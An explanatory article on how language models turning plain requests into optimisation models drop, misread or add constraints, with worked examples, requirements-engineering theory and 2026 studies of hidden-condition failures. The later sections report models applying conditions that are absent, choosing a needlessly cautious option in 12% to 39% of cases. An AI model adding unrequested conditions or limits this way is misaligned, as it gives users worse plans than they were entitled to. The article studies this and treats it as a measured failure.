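# Unstated and ambiguous conditions when language models turn requests into formal constraints

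## Turning a request in words into constraints a solver can use

Mathematical optimisation uses computation to find the best decision that a set of rules allows. Companies and public bodies apply it to logistics, energy, finance and healthcare. Someone must first write the decision in a form a computer can use. Each quantity open to choice becomes a decision variable with a domain, the set of values it may take, such as the whole numbers from zero up. The conditions that every solution must satisfy become constraints, and the quantity to maximise or minimise becomes the objective. A standard way to write the problem is to minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \leq 0$ and $h(x) = 0$, where $x$ stands for the decision variables, $f$ for the objective, and $g$ and $h$ for the constraints. A solver, a program such as Gurobi, then finds the best solution that satisfies the stated constraints.

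Formalisation, the translation of an ordinary request into this form, has long been work for specialists. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work is usually divided. A stakeholder explains the task and the business rules, domain specialists interpret them, experts in operations research (the use of such mathematics in organisations) write the formulas, and modellers write the code. Such people are scarce. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of Gurobi's commercial users had advanced degrees.

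Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write both the formulas and the code from a plain description. Much of the interest concerns people who could not check the mathematics themselves. *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models* (Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that a business manager with no training in optimisation would consult in conversation. *VeriSimpl* (2026) presents a method for checking such translations, intended for the same non-experts and for experts who want a quick prototype. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) is aimed at warehouses and distribution centres, where sensitive data may have to stay on the premises and a small language model has to run locally. The team has put its trained model online.

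These are statements of purpose and don't show how many organisations already plan this way. It is easier to show why mistakes matter. Zhang and colleagues write that a poor formalisation can raise operating costs and slow supply chains, and Li and colleagues add that it can produce plans that nobody can carry out or that break the rules. Wasserkrug and colleagues tried ChatGPT on problems that included where to put vaccination clinics and how to plan radiotherapy for cancer patients.

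### From the request to the result

*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows a small example from start to finish. The request, condensed here, is to transport at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible, given that a golf cart carries four guests, a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of all carts may be golf carts.

The user's part ends there. The language model writes the formal model, with $x$ for the number of golf carts and $y$ for the number of pull carts:

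$$\min\; x + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 4x + y \geq 80, \quad x \leq 0.6(x + y), \quad x, y \geq 0 \text{ and whole.}$$

The objective, the guest constraint and the 60% limit all come straight from the request. The request doesn't state the last condition, that the numbers of carts must be whole and non-negative, so the translation has to add it.

The language model then turns the formulas into a program that calls the solver. With the names shortened, its core looks like this:

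```python
golf = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER, lb=0)
pull = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER, lb=0)
m.setObjective(golf + pull, GRB.MINIMIZE)
m.addConstr(4*golf + pull >= 80)
m.addConstr(golf <= 0.6*(golf + pull))
m.optimize()
```

The two unstated conditions become two settings on each variable, `GRB.INTEGER` for whole numbers and `lb=0` for a lower bound of zero. The last line runs the solver, which returns the status "optimal" and the value 29, made up of 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. If carts could be divided, the value would be about 28.57. The whole-number constraint is therefore binding in this example, meaning that removing it changes the answer. Non-negativity is not binding here, because no plan with a negative number of carts would beat 29.

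*SemOPT* (2026) treats the description, the mathematical model and the solver code as three separate objects. The separation is useful here because a condition can get lost between the description and the model, or between the model and the code.

### Four terms

An implicit constraint is a condition that the user intends but does not state because people take it for granted. For example, the number of carts must be a whole number.

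An ambiguous requirement is a statement with two or more reasonable readings that lead to different formal models. In the 60% rule, for example, "all carts" could mean the carts that go out on this occasion, which makes the limit $0.6(x + y)$, as above. It could also mean all the carts that the golf course owns. The limit would then be a fixed number, which can't be calculated because the request doesn't include the size of the fleet.

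A language model makes a silent assumption when it adopts a reading or a value for something the user left open without telling the user. The published cart model contains another one, because its constraint $4x + y \geq 80$ is right only if each cart makes a single trip. If every cart could go twice, 15 carts would be enough. Most readers would probably assume a single trip too, which is why the assumption is easy to miss.

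A silent error is a wrong formalisation that runs without an error message and returns a plausible answer. (*VeriSimpl* uses nearly the same term, "silent semantic errors".) If the line with the 60% limit were missing from the program, the solver would report 20 carts, all golf carts. That whole number looks plausible, but it breaks a rule the user stated. A silent assumption becomes a silent error whenever the user meant something else, and nobody can tell which it is from the formulas alone.

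A language model may also add an unwanted constraint, which is a condition the user did not intend. For example, Zhang and colleagues found language models that required whole numbers where the request involved only continuous quantities, such as an amount of liquid.

### Dropped conditions and miswritten ones

A formalisation can omit a condition or state it wrongly. Li and colleagues give three examples of wrongly stated conditions: a sign error reverses the objective, so the solver pursues the opposite of what the user wanted; a count that should be whole becomes continuous; and a rule that demands exactly two of something becomes a rule that allows at most two. Their fourth example is an omission that a reader could miss, because the requirement appears in the mathematical model but no line of the code enforces it. Li and colleagues therefore check the formulas against the description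 and the code against the formulas, and count a translation as consistent only if it passes both checks.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar mixture of errors when they inspected one open language model's output on training problems. The model swapped the signs of inflow and outflow in network problems. It also left out linking constraints, which make one decision depend on another, such as a rule that a warehouse can ship goods only if it is open.

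The distinction has a mathematical side. Dropping a constraint can only add solutions for the solver to choose from. If $F$ is the set of solutions that meet every intended condition, and $F'$ the larger set that remains after the loss, then

$$\min_{x \in F'} f(x) \;\leq\; \min_{x \in F} f(x).$$

Dropping a condition enlarges the set of solutions, so the cost the solver reports can be too low but never too high, as with the 20 carts that should have been 29. Miswriting a condition can make the cost too low or too high, since a reversed inequality replaces one set of solutions with a different one, and an unwanted constraint shrinks the set. The two kinds of error can overlap, as when allowing fractions of a cart miswrites the variable's domain but enlarges the set of solutions, just as dropping a condition would.

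A wrong constraint can still give the right solution, depending on the numbers in the model. For example, a hospital may need to keep exactly two operating theatres open, while the formal model requires at most two. If the objective is to cut costs, the solver will close as many theatres as the other constraints permit. If each open theatre brings in money, the solver will open two anyway, and the mistake will stay hidden until the prices change.

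### Why the solver cannot notice

The solver receives variables, domains and formulas. A word such as "cart" can appear only as a variable's label, which does not affect the calculation. The solver does not receive the original request, so it cannot check whether the formulas match it.

Apart from a crash, the solver's possible outputs describe the formal model. Guan and colleagues list results such as "optimal", "infeasible" (no solution satisfies all the constraints) and "unbounded" (the objective can improve without limit). Even the 20 golf carts are correctly called "optimal", because they are the best solution to the problem as coded.

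AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues point out that when a solver reports an unbounded problem, someone may have left out a constraint by accident. But omitting a constraint makes the problem unbounded only if no other constraint bounds the objective. Without the 60% limit, the carts must still carry 80 guests, so the total stays finite and the status stays "optimal".

People therefore have to notice the loss themselves. In the traditional process, as Wasserkrug and colleagues describe it, the optimisation practitioner and the decision-maker talk throughout and often go through several rounds, comparing the solutions with the real problem each time. A manager who uses a language model alone has no practitioner to help. Wasserkrug and colleagues do not expect such a manager to validate the formulas, so they conclude that the assistant must offer some indirect way to check them.

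### Facts about the world

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with working out what a system should do, has had a precise account of this gap since the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave later wrote that the framework defines exactly what it means to complete the work successfully. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the conditions in full. They involve three sets of statements. The requirement $R$ is what the customer wants to be true. The specification $S$ describes what the system will do. The third set, here called $W$ for "world", holds facts about the environment that are true whatever the system does. (Jureta's quotation has $K$, for domain knowledge.) The central condition is

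$$W, S \vdash R,$$

which means that $R$ follows by proof from $W$ and $S$ together. A further condition is that $W$ and $S$ must not contradict each other.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect entries, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It can meet the requirement because of two facts about the turnstile. Every entry follows a push of its own, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The software therefore only has to lock the barrier, quickly, whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins. This prevents pushes from exceeding coins, so entries cannot exceed coins either. The proof fails if either fact is removed. Jackson and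 Zave insist that such properties must be "explicitly described if they are to be exploited".

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses a traffic light to teach the same point. The specification guarantees that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, and the requirement is that their traffic does not collide. The specification implies the requirement only if we also assume that drivers obey the lights and that cars work.

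In these terms, an implicit constraint is a part of $W$ that nobody wrote down. In the golf course example, the requirement is to move 80 guests with few carts, the specification $S$ is the formal model, and the indivisibility of carts is a fact about the world. The turnstile's locked barrier stays shut whether or not anyone has recorded that fact, so the world enforces that part of $W$ while the software runs. But a variable inside a solver can take the value 17.14 unless a constraint or a domain forbids it, so somebody has to copy the fact that carts are indivisible from $W$ into $S$. If nobody does, the problem shows up only later, when staff try to carry out the plan.

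The scheme fits some unstated conditions better than others. A hospital's unspoken rule against nurses working two shifts in a row is an unstated part of $R$, not a fact about the world, since a nurse can physically work both. The quoted conditions cover this rule too, because they require a check that $R$ as a whole expresses all of the customer's desires. Ambiguity also belongs in $R$. In the zoo example, "No one should enter without paying" could suggest a strict sequence of coin, entry, coin, entry. Jackson and Zave's customer does not want that, because it would inconvenience teachers in charge of groups of children. A programmer who encoded the strict sequence would have added an unwanted constraint.

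### The problem as OptiMUS described it

The February 2024 paper by AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues describes OptiMUS, a system of cooperating language-model agents that formulates a problem, writes the code and debugs it. They name four difficulties for the field: ambiguous terms, long problem descriptions, large amounts of data and unreliable outputs. Under ambiguous terms, they note that users "omit common-sense assumptions", such as that a vehicle's capacity is non-negative or that the number of employees is an integer.

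The heading groups omitted and ambiguous conditions together, although an omitted condition has to be added and an ambiguous one requires a choice between readings. Of the two examples, the number of employees is stronger than vehicle capacity, because it is usually what the solver chooses in a staffing problem. In most transport problems the capacity of a vehicle is a known figure, so a constraint that it is not negative has no effect. OptiMUS itself deletes constraints of this type as unnecessary, and the paper's example is the non-negativity of a price. The condition matters when the solver also chooses the capacity, for instance when a company is deciding what size of van to buy.

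*OptiMUS* uses the running example of a factory that wants to maximise its profits within its limits on raw materials, machine time and labour. The request doesn't specify whether production quantities can be negative or fractional. In one of the paper's illustrations, the system's first step states that they must be non-negative and integral. Another illustration shows code for the same factory that declares production as continuous, which would allow fractions. This may only be a simplification for the illustration. It could also be correct, because the request doesn't specify what the factory makes, and production must be in whole numbers for desks but not for paint.

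## What happens when non-negativity is left out: a worked example

Take an invented workshop that makes desks and shelves. A desk earns a profit of 20 and a shelf earns 40. Each desk takes one machine hour and one labour hour, and each shelf takes one machine hour and three labour hours. The workshop has 40 machine hours a week and $L$ labour hours, and the manager asks a language model for the most profitable plan. With $d$ for desks and $s$ for shelves, the correct formal model is

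$$\max\; 20d + 40s \quad \text{subject to} \quad d + s \leq 40, \quad d + 3s \leq L, \quad d, s \geq 0.$$

The manager would probably never think to mention the last condition. (Desks and shelves must also be whole, but the answers come out whole for the first few values of $L$ below, so that condition can wait.)

Suppose there are 150 labour hours. A shelf earns twice as much as a desk for the same machine time, so the best plan is 40 shelves and no desks, for a profit of 1,600. This plan uses only 120 labour hours, which leaves 30 idle.

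Without $d, s \geq 0$, the solver returns −15 desks and 55 shelves, with a profit of 1,900 and the status "optimal". This assumes that the solver applies no bounds when the code gives none, which varies between tools.

### How a negative desk gives back hours

The impossible plan respects both of the limits that remain in the model:

| | Machine hours | Labour hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 shelves | 55 | 165 | 2,200 |
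| −15 desks | −15 | −15 | −300 |
| Total | 40 | 150 | 1,900 |

The 55 shelves alone would exceed each limit by 15 hours. Each negative desk subtracts one hour of each kind, which brings the totals down to exactly 40 and 150.

The correct plan makes 0 desks and leaves 30 labour hours idle. Going from 0 desks to −1 frees one machine hour and one labour hour. One more shelf uses that machine hour and three labour hours, so each exchange uses two of the idle labour hours. It loses 20 on the desk and gains 40 on the shelf, for a net gain of 20. The idle hours are enough for 15 exchanges, which produce the extra 300.

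George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming (optimisation in which every formula is a sum of fixed multiples of the variables), warned against leaving out non-negativity. *Formulating a Linear Programming Model* (Dantzig, 1956) treats each activity as a box, with goods flowing in and out in proportion to the activity's level. Doubling the level doubles the flows, and a negative level reverses them, so an activity that uses up hours starts to supply them. Dantzig therefore rules out negative levels, citing the Mad Hatter's remark to Alice that nobody can take less tea than none. In an exercise from a companion paper, *The Central Mathematical Problem* (Dantzig, 1956), steel production needs bricks and cement for blast furnaces, and students have to work out what negative production would imply, which is presumably that the furnaces turn back into bricks and cement.

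Negative quantities sometimes have a meaning. In Dantzig's example, a negative amount of stock allocated to some use could mean taking stock back. But transport costs money in both directions, and nobody can take back more than is there, so he recommends treating allocation and return as separate activities, each with a level of zero or more. The same applies to the workshop. If it could rent a machine hour and a labour hour together for 20, it really could make 55 shelves and earn 1,900, but renting should then be a separate variable with its own price and limit.

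### When the error changes nothing

The effect of the omission depends on $L$. Profit in this example can be split into two parts that match the two limits:

$$20d + 40s = 10(d + s) + 10(d + 3s) \leq 10 \cdot 40 + 10L = 400 + 10L.$$

No plan can earn more than $400 + 10L$, and a plan reaches that figure only if it uses every hour of both kinds. Without non-negativity such a plan always exists. Subtracting $d + s = 40$ from $d + 3s = L$ gives $2s = L - 40$, and hence

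$$s = \frac{L - 40}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{120 - L}{2}.$$

The number of desks drops below zero only when $L$ exceeds 120. With 100 labour hours, both models give 10 desks, 30 shelves and a profit of 1,400. A manager who tries the program in such a week gets a correct plan and has no reason to suspect an error. If the workshop then hires more staff and $L$ rises to 150, the same program returns the impossible plan.

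The faulty model also fails when $L$ is below 40, because the number of shelves becomes negative. With 30 labour hours, it gives 45 desks, $-5$ shelves and a profit of 700, while the best feasible plan is 30 desks for a profit of 600. So the omission is harmless between 40 and 120 labour hours.

According to *NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark for translating descriptions and data into optimisation models, errors of meaning pass compilation and show up as a different objective value. In the workshop example, leaving out non-negativity does change the value at 150 hours, but this reveals the error only to somebody who already knows that the answer should be 1,600. At 100 hours, the value is correct even though the condition is missing. Faulty formalisations with correct values also occur in practice. Li and colleagues had experts inspect 6,292 formalisations written by language models and found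 that, for some models, up to 31.1% of those with the correct objective value still contained a fault of some kind, not necessarily a missing bound.

The faulty model can also mislead a manager about whether to pay for more labour. The lecture notes *Decision Models* explain the shadow price of a constraint, which is the value of one more unit of the limited resource. In their example, a shelving manufacturer has 750 units of unused assembly capacity, so another unit is worth nothing. At 150 hours, our workshop has 30 unused labour hours, so another hour is also worth nothing. But the faulty model's profit is $400 + 10L$, which makes each extra labour hour appear to be worth 10. A manager who therefore paid 8 an hour for overtime would lose the full 8 on each hour.

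### When the solver reports an unbounded problem

If a shelf earns 15 instead of 40 and the 150 labour hours stay the same, the best real plan is now 40 desks and no shelves, for a profit of 800.

Without non-negativity, the solver can add a desk and remove a shelf. The machine hours stay the same, the labour hours fall by two, and the profit rises by 5, because the desk brings in 20 and the shelf would have brought in 15. Nothing in the model limits how many times the solver can repeat this exchange. A plan with 1,040 desks and minus 1,000 shelves satisfies both limits and earns 5,800, and further exchanges earn more. The solver therefore reports that the problem is unbounded and returns no optimal plan. This form of the error is easy to notice and the least harmful, since there is no plan for anyone to carry out by mistake.

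### Why the solver ends up where a limit is missing

A solver can arrive at minus 15 desks, which a person planning by hand would never try, because of the geometry of linear problems. Dantzig draws the permitted plans as a region on a graph and slides a line of constant cost across it until the line only just touches the region. This happens at a corner or along an edge, where the plan is exactly at one or more limits. In Dantzig's example, the lowest cost is −12 with the limit $x_1 + 2x_2 \leq 6$, but without that limit the line can slide forever and there is no lowest cost. So if a modeller deletes a limit that the best plan had reached, the solution moves until another limit stops it, if there is one.

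The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This can be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

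The workshop differs from Russell's case because its objective includes both products. Each negative desk lowers the profit by 20, but the solver still chooses negative desks because the freed hours earn more on the other product. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem that makes this trade explicit. In their setting, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which all compete for the same resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The objective given to a machine includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources, and spending them on an included attribute would improve the objective, so the state could not be final.

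This is the same kind of exchange as desks for shelves. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's lowest values are facts about the world, and the optimisation can't go below them. The lowest possible number of desks is zero, but the faulty model leaves out that limit, so the exchanges continue until the labour runs out.

An extreme value is not always a mistake, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome of their theorem may not be suboptimal, and the correct plan at 150 hours also sets desks to their minimum. Including every attribute people care about in the objective does not always prevent a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the theory to such objectives and finds conditions under which the optimum can still be catastrophic.

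*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that Russell's remark is likely to hold when something is maximised or minimised to an unusual degree, and is less obvious when the target is an ordinary value. The workshop bears this out. If the manager wanted any plan that earns at least 1,400, the faulty model with 150 labour hours would still permit 10 desks and 30 shelves, and the solver might return that. It would also permit minus 15 desks, so the manager would be relying on luck. (The post goes on to argue that ordinary targets are risky too when events are random, because a system can then gain by suppressing the randomness. Nothing in the workshop is random.)

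Dantzig ran into a missing limit himself. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), he recalls going on a diet in the early 1950s and letting a computer choose the menu from over 500 foods. The program had to keep calories under 1,500 a day and maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus its water. The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar, a data error that arose because his source listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day.

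The data were correct this time. Dantzig tried four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". The missing salt limit is a clear example of an implicit constraint. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes, and the computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. After he limited bran, the menu included two pounds of molasses. According to Dantzig, this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

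### Fractions of a desk

If the profit per shelf is 40 again, non-negativity is restored, and there are 101 labour hours, the formulas give 9.5 desks and 30.5 shelves, with a profit of 1,410. The manager cannot sell half a desk or half a shelf, and may be tempted to round. Rounding both numbers up gives 10 desks and 31 shelves, which need 41 machine hours and 103 labour hours, exceeding both limits. Rounding both down stays within the limits but earns only 1,380.

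The best whole-number profit is 1,400, because every whole-number plan earns a multiple of 20 and no plan earns more than 1,410. Two plans reach it, one with 10 desks and 30 shelves and the other with 8 desks and 31 shelves. Rounding 9.5 desks and 30.5 shelves up or down cannot produce the second plan.

Whether the fractions are wrong depends on what the variables mean. The textbook chapter *Integer Programming* accepts 58½ cars an hour if the number is an average rate of production. Similarly, if the workshop can leave a half-finished desk until the following week, 9.5 desks and 30.5 shelves a week means 19 desks and 61 shelves every two weeks, and the profit of 1,410 a week is achievable. Minus 15 desks has no comparable meaning unless the problem adds an activity such as renting. Non-negativity is therefore safer to add without asking than a whole-number requirement.

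### A condition too many

A translator that accounts for non-negativity may still write the condition wrongly. Suppose it interprets "non-negative" as "at least one desk" and writes $d \geq 1$ instead of $d \geq 0$. With 150 labour hours and a profit of 40 per shelf, the solver returns 1 desk and 39 shelves for a profit of 1,580, which is 20 less than with the correct constraint.

The loss is much smaller than the imaginary gain of 300, but the mistake is harder to see, because a plan for one desk and 39 shelves looks sensible, unlike a plan for minus 15 desks. The workshop could follow the one-desk plan for years. At 100 labour hours the unwanted constraint has no effect, because the best plan includes 10 desks anyway.

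### Three outcomes

Leaving out non-negativity can be harmless for now, silently wrong or loud. To see what decides between them, let a shelf earn $p$ and keep the desk at 20. The earlier way of splitting the profit becomes

$$20d + ps = \frac{60 - p}{2}(d + s) + \frac{p - 20}{2}(d + 3s).$$

If $p$ is between 20 and 60, both fractions are positive, so the limits on hours also limit the profit. The faulty model then has the same solution as before for every price in this range. If $p$ is below 20, the solver can increase profit without limit by trading shelves for desks. If $p$ is above 60, it can do the same by giving up three desks for each extra shelf.

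| Profit per shelf | Labour hours | Result without non-negativity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 20 and 60 | 40 to 120 | The correct plan | Harmless for now |
| Between 20 and 60 | Under 40 or over 120 | An impossible plan with too high a profit | Silently wrong |
| Under 20 or over 60 | Any number | "Unbounded" | Loud |

In a linear model like this one, leaving out non-negativity is harmless if the condition would not have been binding. If it would have been binding, the solver returns a wrong plan when the remaining constraints still limit the profit, and a warning that the profit is unbounded when they don't.

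Even without a warning, a manager will notice a minus sign in a plan for two products. The sign is easy to miss when there are hundreds of products or when the software passes on only the total profit. Whether the missing constraint causes an error also depends on figures that change in the ordinary course of business, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the model is right, and a test has to vary those figures.

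## Why models omit conditions that people take for granted

The difficulty is older than language models. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted programs to reason from common-sense facts written in logic, and he ran into what he called the qualification problem. His paper *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of a rule for crossing a river by rowboat. The rule would have to require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and fit each other. Someone can always think of another requirement, and the growing list makes the rule almost impossible to apply.

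McCarthy develops the point with an old puzzle, in a passage headed *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries there. A standard formalisation describes each situation by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the task is to get from 331 to 000. McCarthy asks what justifies the step from the English text to those three numbers.

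Some of the conditions missing from the missionaries and cannibals puzzle are ordinary facts that someone could write down, such as that rowing across a river doesn't change the number of missionaries. But McCarthy imagines a person who proposes walking upstream and crossing by a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. If bridges are ruled out, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak, and later that a sea monster may swallow it.

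A solver resembles this person in that it will use anything the formal model's variables allow, such as minus 15 desks. But its solution can't include a bridge if the model has no variable for one.

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, does without a complete list. It starts from the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and adds the conjecture that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ prevents the crossing, and let $A(P)$ stand for the known facts. For any property $\Phi$, circumscription then asserts

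$$A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \to P(x)) \;\to\; \forall x\,(P(x) \to \Phi(x)).$$

In words, if the facts would still hold with a narrower property $\Phi$ in place of $P$, then only things that have $\Phi$ have $P$. When the facts mention no obstacle, $\Phi$ can be a property that nothing has, so we can conclude that nothing prevents the crossing. If somebody adds that a leak prevents the crossing, this choice of $\Phi$ no longer fits the facts, so the conclusion doesn't follow anymore.

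McCarthy thought it safe to assume that a puzzle contains nothing beyond what it mentions and what common sense adds, because that is the convention for puzzles. He wrote that in a real river crossing, the same conclusion would only be a hypothesis. A factory manager's request is more like the real crossing, since the factory may have conditions that the request doesn't mention.

Language models don't follow an explicit rule of this kind, but they learn from text by people who share the usual assumptions, so they often arrive at the normal reading anyway. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 short brainteasers, suggests how the same training can mislead them. In most of the examples a model has seen, a nearby destination is a reason to walk, and the model recommends walking even when the purpose of the trip requires a car.

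### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In February 2026 a question of this type spread on social media. Somebody wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

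A model could fail because it lacks information about what a car wash needs, or because that information has too little influence on its answer. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and got the wrong answer every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up is a leading question, but it doesn't supply the missing fact.

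Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, each giving figures for an impossible task. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. The best of 12 models pointed out the problem and declined the task only 54.8% of the time. For four models, the researchers took the responses that had noticed the problem but done the calculation anyway, and asked about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, which was close to guaranteed because the original responses had already mentioned the problem. The result doesn't show whether the models had the fact available in the many cases where they never mentioned it.

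More direct evidence comes from Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They examined two open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect whether a hidden condition applied to a question. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. A probe can succeed by picking up differences in wording, so the causal test that followed matters more. The researchers recorded the model's internal state while it processed a version of the question that stated the condition, then copied that state into a run on the version that omitted the condition.

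In Qwen3-14B, the right answer's log-probability lead over the tempting one rose from 1.40 to 7.78. In GPT-OSS-20B, it barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.42. The probe may have found a representation of the condition that doesn't affect that model's decision, or the researchers may have needed to copy more than one layer. The causal evidence for usable but unused knowledge therefore comes from only one model.

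### How distance outweighs the condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how the condition and the distance combine in seven open-weight models. They computed a score directly from the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. If a model treated the car's presence as a true constraint, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance, because walking never gets the car washed. If the condition were only one consideration among several, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee-shop curve moved down by some amount $\delta$:

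$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta.$$

All seven models showed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. For example, at 10 metres Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. A score of 4.9 still makes walking about 130 times as likely as driving. Driving first became more likely than walking at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

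Six models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but its preference for walking also weakened as distance increased. It only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer.

In optimisation terms, these models treat a constraint like a penalty in the objective, which a strong enough attraction can outweigh. The finding is limited because the sweeps cover only three errands (the other two are filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre) and the scoring did not let the models reason in writing before they answered.

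### Which conditions models miss

To find out how widely this happens, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and tested 14 models on them. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with a hidden condition. The models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average, but accuracy depended heavily on the kind of condition.

| Kind of condition | Example | Average accuracy |
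|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop must be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car can't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest kind of condition for 12 of the 14 models. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one. Tang found a similar weakness in eight models, which averaged 40% on implicit physical constraints, although that category has only five questions.

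### Conditions that models apply when they are absent

A model that always recommends driving will answer the car-wash question correctly, so a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model responded to the condition. To test for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the condition and reverses the better choice. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five human raters judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the action.

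The researchers then measured selectivity. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model makes the cautious choice, such as driving, when the condition applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it makes the same choice after the edit has removed the condition. Selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

GPT-5.4 made the cautious choice in 91.6% of trials when the condition applied and in 30.6% when it didn't, so its selectivity is $0.916 - 0.306 = 0.610$. A model that always made the cautious choice would have perfect accuracy on the first version of each pair and a selectivity of $1 - 1 = 0$. Here are four of the ten models tested, with the human raters for comparison:

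| | Cautious choice when the condition applies | Same choice when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

When the condition was absent, the ten models made the cautious choice 12% to 39% of the time, compared with about 10% for the raters. The raters' figures somewhat overstate their performance, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. Every model applied an absent condition more often than it missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy because it never missed a condition in these trials, but it ranked fourth on selectivity.

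Models applied absent conditions at similar rates in all five families, between 19% and 28% of the time. They missed real conditions mainly in the presence family, in 27% of trials, compared with 8% or less in the other families. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right when the condition applied. So on these questions, the strongest models of July 2026 almost never omitted real conditions but still often added unwanted ones. Some models' training data may have included the famous car-wash question, which could have improved their results.

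### What prompting fixed

Jo's study suggests that prompting can help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 0% when given only the question, and 85% when also told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. Supplying facts instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, achieved only 30%, and combining the two achieved 95%. In all 17 successes with the four steps alone, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had focused on the person. This fits the idea that the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, because writing down the goal puts the condition into the text from which the model continues.

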